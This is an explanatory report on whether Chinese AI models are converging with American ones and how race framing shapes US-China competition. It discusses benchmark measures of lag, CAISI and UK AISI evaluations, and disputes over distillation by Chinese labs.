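# Whether rival states' AI capabilities converge, and how race framing affects cooperation

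## The two questions and how they are connected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject of rivalry between the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build the most capable AI systems. American officials usually describe the rivalry as a race. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Describing the rivalry as a race implies that the state that builds the most advanced AI first will dominate the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as one example of how far this idea has spread.

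The claim has grown stronger over time. A post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis recounts that a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives was already urging the country to win "the AI race" in 2020, when it was often unclear whether anyone meant more than ordinary economic competition. The stronger version, in which the first state with powerful enough AI decides the future for everyone else, became prominent in 2024. Essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did the most to spread it. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Some advocates look beyond AGI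 to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people.

Two questions about this claim are easy to confuse. The first, an empirical one, is whether rival states' AI capabilities and their gains from AI converge over time, or whether an early lead grows. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines whether a lead tends to be self-limiting or self-reinforcing. A lead fades if rivals can copy, invest and catch up, but it grows if the leader's AI helps it build better AI or pays for more data centres than the rival can afford.

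The other question is what effect it has when officials call the contest a race. Doing so might change which safety rules they pass, or whether they think talks with the rival are worth having. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the narrative as both a description and a political tool that officials and companies use to argue against regulation. The narrative could be used this way even if it were accurate.

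What connects the questions is the value of a lead. Take a government that could raise its chance of arriving first by skipping some safety tests. Let *p* be the rise in that chance, *V* the worth of being first, *r* the extra probability of a disaster and *L* the disaster's cost. On this simple reckoning the shortcut pays only if

*p* × *V* > *r* × *L*.

If skipping the tests adds ten percentage points to the chance of being first and one point to the chance of disaster, it is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than a tenth of the harm a disaster would do. If the rival can do everything the leader can six months later, the prize shrinks to whatever a state can gain in those six months and keep afterwards, and a risk that looked acceptable may no longer be. The Council on Foreign Relations also asks whether it matters who reaches AGI first if both countries get there perhaps six months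 apart. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that an American lead has a marginal benefit, but that this does not justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive.

A lead can be valuable even when the lag is short. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is much less clear, he says, that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. So *V* depends on whether the states are already fighting for survival, and on what the leader is willing to do with its head start.

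A very large *V* also doesn't prove that racing is wise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors that put survival first. These assumptions might motivate a race, but the paper concludes that if they hold, the race is extremely dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain total superiority has a motive to attack before the rival finishes, so *L* rises along with *V*.

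Governments also act on what they believe *V* to be, so the words used to describe AI matter. Calling AI a race with one winner means claiming that the prize is large and that only one side can have it. If that is false, both sides may still take the risks for a prize that neither can win. Race framing can also affect whether capabilities converge. If American talk of a race leads China to spend more on AI, the gap may narrow as a result.

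Mateusz separates the case for racing into four claims that its advocates usually make all at once:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the expense.
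- Trying to get it remains the best bet even after rivals react.

Evidence about convergence mainly helps us judge whether the United States can achieve dominance in time, while evidence about race framing mainly helps us judge how rivals react. Whether American dominance would be good is a value judgement that measuring the capability gap cannot settle.

### Four meanings of "winning"

Amodei argues for an American lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities that lead would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last. The answers differ considerably because people use "winning" to mean at least four things.

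Sometimes leading in AI means having the best model. A model is a program produced by training on large amounts of data, and the frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. A state leads in this sense while one of its companies has the top model, which may be only until a foreign competitor's next release.

Sometimes it means reaching AGI first. This meaning comes closest to supplying a finish line. It matters to its advocates because AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could build a better one still, so superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. But definitions of AGI differ. Rendall and colleagues set it at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Two governments using these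 definitions could disagree about whether anyone had reached AGI. CNAS also allows that AGI's arrival might not be a single event or observable to outsiders.

Winning can also mean gaining the most economically. That depends on how widely a country's firms use AI and how much more they produce with it, whoever made the model. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, proposed a narrower test, under which America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses its "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres and software on which AI runs. Such a market share brings income to the sellers, but a country that buys its AI abroad and uses it well could still increase its output more.

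It can also mean lasting military superiority, which requires a state to turn AI into working weapons, intelligence or cyber operations and to keep its advantage after the rival responds. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that armed forces need models they have tested, certified and fitted into their operations, which may not be the newest ones. An army already using last year's model could be better off than one still waiting for approval to use this year's.

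Success in one sense does not automatically bring success in the others. CNAS argues that even a state with AGI would gain wealth or power only after applying it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, write that American companies have a narrow lead in frontier models but that the United States is behind China in manufacturing, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Graylin puts China's share at 54 percent of the world's installations. Robots are only one part of economic use, however, and an American advantage in software or services might be worth more.

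### Races, race framing and arms races

In this report, a race is behaviour in which two or more competitors each speed up to reach something before the other does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that a race requires at least two competitors trying to win. Two rivals are therefore not in a race if one is sprinting and the other is working towards something else.

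Race framing describes AI development as a contest with a finish line and one winner. Officials can use this framing when no race is under way, and states can race while their leaders speak only of cooperation. Competition also takes forms that the framing leaves out. Graylin contrasts the simple race to a benchmark with an "innovation race", in which many can win over many rounds, and a "platform race", in which companies compete indefinitely for users and developers.

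An arms race is a narrower kind of race, in which states build up military power in response to each other's build-up. American officials use the phrase loosely. In a clip played at a Brookings discussion, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States could not lose "the AI arms race" to China. The host noted that the administration uses racing language to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. A power station for a commercial data centre is not a weapon, but the data centre could also run military software, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which use its owner intends.

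That uncertainty can lead to a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. The United States might build up military AI only to deter an attack, and China might mistake this for preparation to attack and build up its own. Each would then have more reason to fear the other. Arbel and Tokson argue that race framing can create such a dilemma where none existed, because each country's faster investment signals aggressive intent to the other.

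Convergence, or "catching up", means that a gap is shrinking, so a claim of convergence should specify how the gap is measured. Suppose the leader scores 90 out of 100 on a test and the follower scores 80, and a year later they score 98 and 95. The gap in scores has fallen from ten points to three. But the lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, may have stayed at six months throughout, because scores rise more slowly as they near the maximum.

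Two states are at parity when the gap between their AI capabilities is too small to give either a usable advantage, even if their scores differ. How small the gap must be depends on the use. A state six months behind in customer-service chatbots would still be at parity, because it has lost very little. The same lag in finding software flaws would be a serious weakness, because its rival may be able to break into its networks for half a year.

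### The main positions

Some want the United States to gain a decisive lead. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), for example, calls for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project so that the United States reaches AGI before China and dominates the technology. Others expect parity. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks Chinese laboratories would follow an American breakthrough closely enough to deny the United States a monopoly. A third group, represented by Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, expects leadership to split between domains, with American companies concentrating on AGI while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Rendall and colleagues want states to avoid racing altogether, because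 a race could end in war or in the loss of human control over AI, and all sides would then lose.

Despite their different labels, these positions overlap. Bauschard rejects the race narrative but agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. CNAS advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China about AGI, but also to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Much of the disagreement is over how large *V* is and how much pursuing it adds to *r*.

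### Why the evidence concerns two countries

Nearly all the evidence is about the United States and China because they are the two states at or near the frontier. Kommersant's *«Миру следует опасаться китайского превосходства в области ИИ»*, a Russian digest of the world's press, cites a 2026 index of AI innovation by a Chinese research institute and Peking University that puts both countries far ahead of all others. The Indian broadcaster Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reports that, for 2025, Stanford University counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions and 35 from Chinese ones. Both states also have nuclear weapons, so a confrontation between them would endanger everyone else.

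According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West, so most of the evidence about the effects of race framing comes from American rather than Chinese politics. Findings about the United States and China also may not apply to other states. If China stays close behind the United States, it does so with engineers and industry on a scale that few other countries could match.

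## How far apart American and Chinese AI models are

In April 2026 Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), stated that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) was typical of the headlines. Less than three weeks later the U.S. government office that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

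Both figures can be correct, because one gives the gap as a percentage of a score and the other gives it in months, and the two groups used different tests.

### Difference, lag and ratio

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The simplest measure of the gap between two models is the difference in their scores on a benchmark. Anyone can look up this difference, but its size depends on the benchmark's scale and how hard its tasks are.

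*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous newsletter writer, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier models were as capable as the follower's models are now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Published estimates are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking estimate requires a forecast.

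Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one from six months ago. The backward-looking lag is six months, whether the newest American model is slightly or vastly better than that older one. But catching up with a vastly better model would probably take much longer.

The ratio of capability is how many times more the leader can do than the follower, and measuring it requires a unit with a true zero. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering double about every four months.

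A lag converts into a ratio if capability grows by regular doubling. Say the leader's capability at time *t* is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *D* is the doubling time in months. A follower on the same path but *L* months later has *C*(*t* − *L*). Dividing one by the other leaves

ratio = 2^(*L*/*D*).

If the length of the tasks AI models can do doubles every four months, a model with an eight-month lead can do tasks four times as long. If the American model can do 16-hour tasks, the Chinese one can do 4-hour tasks. Eight months later, they can do 64-hour and 16-hour tasks. The lag is still eight months and the ratio is still four, but the difference has grown from 12 hours to 48.

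If progress speeds up, the lag can shrink even as the ratio grows. With a doubling time of seven months, an eight-month lag means a ratio of about 2.2. If the doubling time falls to four months and the lag to six, the ratio rises to about 2.8. The newsletter writer thezvi made a similar point in *On Kimi K3* when he wrote that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

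The conversion is rough because it assumes both countries' models follow the same curve. A model that can do tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as useful. Someone who wants many short tasks done cheaply may gain nothing from a model that can do longer ones.

### What 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI took its figure from the Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce ratings on a scale modelled on chess Elo ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

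That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. With the same votes, adding 1,000 points to every model's Arena rating would make the lead 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4 percent.

What the 39 points do give is a chance of winning. On the usual Elo formula, the higher-rated model wins a share of comparisons equal to

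1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So we would expect people to prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is close to even. But the votes measure which answers people like, and if both models answer an ordinary question well, we can't learn much from the vote about which could do something harder. Stanford HAI used ratings that adjust for style, which removes part of this problem. It also cites 2025 research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the Arena itself, since developers can test variants of a model and learn from the site's data.

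The Arena does show convergence, but most of it happened by early 2025. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). A lead of 300 points corresponds to winning about 85 percent of comparisons. By February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, close enough to win about half of their comparisons. The lead had grown to 39 points by March 2026, although newspapers described the gap as newly closed.

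Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, follows a different test, LiveBench, which scores models out of 100 on questions, puzzles and other tasks. In its figures of 5 October 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap of 2.3 points is about 3 percent of the American score, down from 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, gives a figure of 6 percent for June.

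A percentage gap is more meaningful on LiveBench than on the Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means a model earned no points. Scores near the maximum can still make a gap look small, so it is useful to compare the points each model missed. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, a difference of 14 percent. Even by this measure the two are close, and the gap has narrowed within a single year. However, this compares only the best model from each country, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

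### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI adapted Item Response Theory, a method from school examinations, by treating AI models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions. If one pupil answers ten easy questions correctly and another answers ten hard ones, they get the same raw mark, but the second is probably more able. The method accounts for this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, using all the pupils' right and wrong answers.

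In the version CAISI chose, model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

Chinese AI models trail American ones by roughly eight months, according to trend lines that CAISI drew through the best models from each country, plotted by release date. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 AI models from their results on 16 benchmarks. Its statistical method assumes that a model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

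On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), which is about 12. (CAISI's later description of the scale, tenfold per 400 points, would make it 14.) Twelve times the odds doesn't mean solving twelve times as many tasks. How it looks in percentages depends on the difficulty of the tasks:

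| Share of equally hard tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro solves | Share GPT-5.5 should solve | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 1% | 11% | 10 |

A large gap in ability almost disappears on a test that is easy for both models, and much of it disappears on a test that is too hard for both. CAISI's results show this pattern. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by zero to seven percentage points on six of the nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics contests, science questions and a well-known software test. It led by 33 to 39 points on the other three, which test abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) and moving software from one programming language to another (PortBench). The first six alone would suggest near parity, although the evaluation found a lag of eight months.

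### Who chooses the tests

DeepSeek's published results imply a lag of only about two months, because they show V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out that much earlier. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and any developer has a reason to favour those its model does well on. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

Another possible reason for the disagreement is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. DeepSeek could have trained on public benchmarks unintentionally, but it couldn't easily have trained on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not released, or on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set. Its model did much worse on both. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, it scored 74 percent to Opus 4.6's 79, while on PortBench it scored 44 percent to Opus's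 60.

Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. The widest gap was on the hacking test, whose challenges CAISI drew from an existing university platform. (DeepSeek's score there is an estimate from part of the test.) Scores on these three tests are also the furthest below the maximum, so the tests would show a gap in ability even if nobody had trained on test questions.

CAISI's eight-month estimate depends partly on how it combined the results. It weighted five domains equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles, where DeepSeek is weakest, make up two fifths of the total. Mathematics, where DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests, makes up one fifth. A university choosing a model to help with mathematics could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was hardly behind. The statistical model also gives each AI a single ability score, which poorly describes one that is excellent at mathematics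 and mediocre at hacking.

CAISI also has reason to avoid publishing a small gap, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has used its work to promote American products. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Lutnick announced through NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, that it showed "American AI dominates".

It did publish results that favour DeepSeek, including the mathematics scores and the finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own reported score on one science test, to make sure it had set the model up properly. Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench tests, so the best check is whether other evaluators find a similar lag.

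The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares American models with two Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 70 short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, an American model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier in hacking. UK AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks its set-up slightly understates what open-weight models can do. The results support a lag of several months, but the lag on the short tasks is smaller than CAISI's overall figure, even though CAISI found the widest gap in hacking.

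### Kimi K3

The same disagreement came up in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous 50 days. According to thezvi, the news site Axios announced that China had erased America's lead, citing the Arena.

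Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks was unbalanced. Of these, 24 tested either vision or agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. None tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and none was a demanding test of mathematics. The list does support the claim that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding, and scaling01 accepts that claim.

The estimated lag for this model varies widely with the index. On the index from the firm Artificial Analysis, an average that gives agent and short coding tasks 58 percent of the weight, scaling01 calculates a lag of about a month and a half. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds with a version of the examination method that CAISI uses, he estimates 4.4 to 5.3 months, though this estimate is unofficial and based partly on Moonshot's own results. Thezvi guessed that the lag was six months, and at least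 four.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to estimate when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026. He expected this to happen 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This is compatible with Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of five months, which doesn't depend on how good Mythos Preview was because Kimi K3 scored well below it.

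Kimi K3 did worst at hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had models attack 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Models earn credit on this test, ExploitBench, for each stage from triggering a flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

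The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

These tests were preliminary, and the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, those models would have refused such requests from an ordinary Anthropic or OpenAI customer, while Kimi K3 helped despite its safeguards. The results therefore compare the models that developers in the two countries possess, which is the relevant comparison for military or intelligence use. A criminal choosing among public models in July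 2026 might have found the gap much smaller, or reversed.

### Models that companies have not released

Nearly every lag above is measured from public release dates, but companies have their models before then. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, release dates understate the American lead.

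ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds two months to the usual lag because there are signs that Chinese companies rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best ones internal for months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate. Outsiders can't measure the extra lag directly because they can't test models they don't have access to.

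The correction matters for AI companies, which can use their unreleased models for research, and for governments, which might get early access to them. Factories and law firms can't use a model until it is released, so for most of the economy the release date is the right one to count from.

### Whether the gap is closing

A lag measured on any one day also depends on the timing of releases. The best Chinese score rises only when a Chinese company publishes a better model, and until then the measured lag grows by one day each day. An example comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka's tracker, as summarized in Japanese on the news aggregator Headtopics (2026). When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, the model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

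Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Four Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145 on the index, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154 over the same period. The margins of error for these models run from about two points to about eight, so the differences among the four Chinese models, all under one point, are too small to be meaningful, but the American rise is large enough to notice.

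In May 2026 the gap looked narrower. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, whatever their country, had been four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, but this is only indirect evidence about the gap between China and the US. UK AISI also saw the gap in hacking ability narrow, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Its researchers warned against projecting this trend forward, because two American models had made unusually large jumps in April that no open-weight model had yet matched.

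In late 2026, the measured lag was back near its average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months in December. ChinaTalk gives six to seven months before its adjustment, but it relies mainly on Epoch AI, so these figures are not independent. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag may grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and to the outputs of American models, although nobody had measured a nine-month lag when it made this prediction.

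In late 2026, the measured gap between American and Chinese models depended heavily on the test used. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the current Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests that make up the index. On an early version, which Raschka still uses so that he can compare models over time, the same two models scored 368 and 337, a gap of 8 percent. The 28 percent gap is also much larger than Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of 3 percent, but most of that difference comes from using a different test.

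Chinese models have converged with American ones on some measures. They went from far behind to nearly level on the Arena, mostly by the first few weeks of 2025, and closed most of the gap on LiveBench during 2026. Both involve tasks that the leading models of both countries can already do fairly well. When evaluators combine many tests and give proper weight to the hard ones, the Chinese lag has fluctuated around seven months since 2023 without a clear trend. The lag in hacking may have shortened, but it is hard to be confident of this given the results for Kimi K3.

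The combined measures better show whether the United States has capabilities that China lacks, because they depend less on which tests a developer has prepared for. On those measures, China is not catching up. With task length doubling every four months, a lag of six and a half months means the best American models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best Chinese models can, and the difference in hours keeps growing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, complains that people in Washington still describe China as about to overtake the United States, despite a year of evaluations that put it months behind.

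A steady lag is also hard to reconcile with the opposite view, that computing power is decisive. American companies have far more of it than their Chinese rivals, so if that view were right, the lag should have grown. In August 2026, the newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* expressed some puzzlement that the Americans, with such an advantage in resources, still "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

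## Why followers catch up and what could widen the gap

American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, or compute, and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). Chinese models have still stayed about seven months behind American ones, on average, since 2023. One reason is that a follower can reuse much of what the leader paid to discover. Another is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, so a follower can soon reach capabilities that only the leader has the compute for now.

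### Published methods, open weights and people

When a company publishes a method, its rivals only have to read it and test it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, builds on published work. A language model has to keep track of the text it has read, which usually takes more computing as the text gets longer. An earlier design called DeltaNet keeps a compact memory and removes outdated associations as it stores new ones. Gated DeltaNet added a setting for how fast the memory fades. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, Moonshot's version lets each channel of the memory fade at its own rate. Moonshot then published the code that runs it, so American companies can use the improvement too.

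Publishing a model's weights shares the whole model rather than just a method. This probably helps Chinese companies learn from each other more than it helps them learn from the leading American companies, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. American companies also publish weights, but not those of their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's capabilities index puts gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one on the Arena grew between August 2024 and March 2026.

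Researchers also take what they know with them when they move. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, turned down a job offer from a senior Apple executive and went home to start a company, according to a CNN report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Alex Colville describes meeting three of the company's senior researchers in Beijing in April 2026, two of whom had also studied at Carnegie Mellon. These cases are too few to measure the effect, and they are evidence of shared training rather than stolen company secrets, but they make it less surprising that Moonshot can do original work.

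The quickest way to catch up would be to steal a model's weights, since the thief would have the model as soon as the copying finished. The files can fit on a single hard drive. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). But a thief would still need powerful hardware to run the model and would not necessarily learn how to build the next one. American officials have accused Moonshot of theft, but they allege that it trained on a model's answers, a method called distillation, not that it took the weights. There is much less public evidence about stolen weights than about distillation.

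### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include reasoning steps, the new model can learn those too. Companies use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has called this legitimate use "vital", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Elon Musk has acknowledged that his company distilled OpenAI's models when developing Grok.

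The dispute with China is about distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of the exchanges, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

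In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the companies spread requests over pools of premium accounts to stay under usage limits. Beijing has rejected the accusations as unfounded.

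The advisory lists 12 American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but three of the 12 came out later. By Epoch AI's dates, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek might have used them for a later version of V3, such as the one it released that December, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The error doesn't show that the distillation never happened, and Anthropic had already traced accounts to Moonshot through technical records. But it makes the advisory weak evidence about which American models DeepSeek used for which of its own, and when.

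The advisory's argument about cost is stronger. The agencies point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained from other models. A follower that trains on answers from a rival's model benefits from some of the rival's spending, which doesn't appear in the follower's own accounts.

### How much distillation explains Kimi K3

Less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He cited information held by the government but published no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but did not explain what he meant. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence.

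One objection concerns timing. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. He thinks that was too little time for anyone to generate enough data, train such a strong model on it and release it, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. This is a good argument against Fable as the main source, but a weaker one against Moonshot having used a small amount of Fable data at the very end of training.

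Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested Kimi K3 and found that it identified itself as Claude in a sizeable share of its answers. According to Colville, Greenblatt concluded that Moonshot had used data from an older Claude model, but not from frontier models like Fable 5. A model could also pick up the name from Claude's writing on the web, so the name alone is weak evidence, but together with the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, it makes some distillation from Claude very likely. The agencies repeated the claim about Fable in September, so it is still in dispute.

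Even if Moonshot did use Fable, it would still be unclear how much that helped. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, argues that distillation matters less as models improve, because a top model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. This takes a great deal of compute, wherever the first examples came from. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called Kimi K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The head of the Arena told The Information that the model casts doubt on the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by copying.

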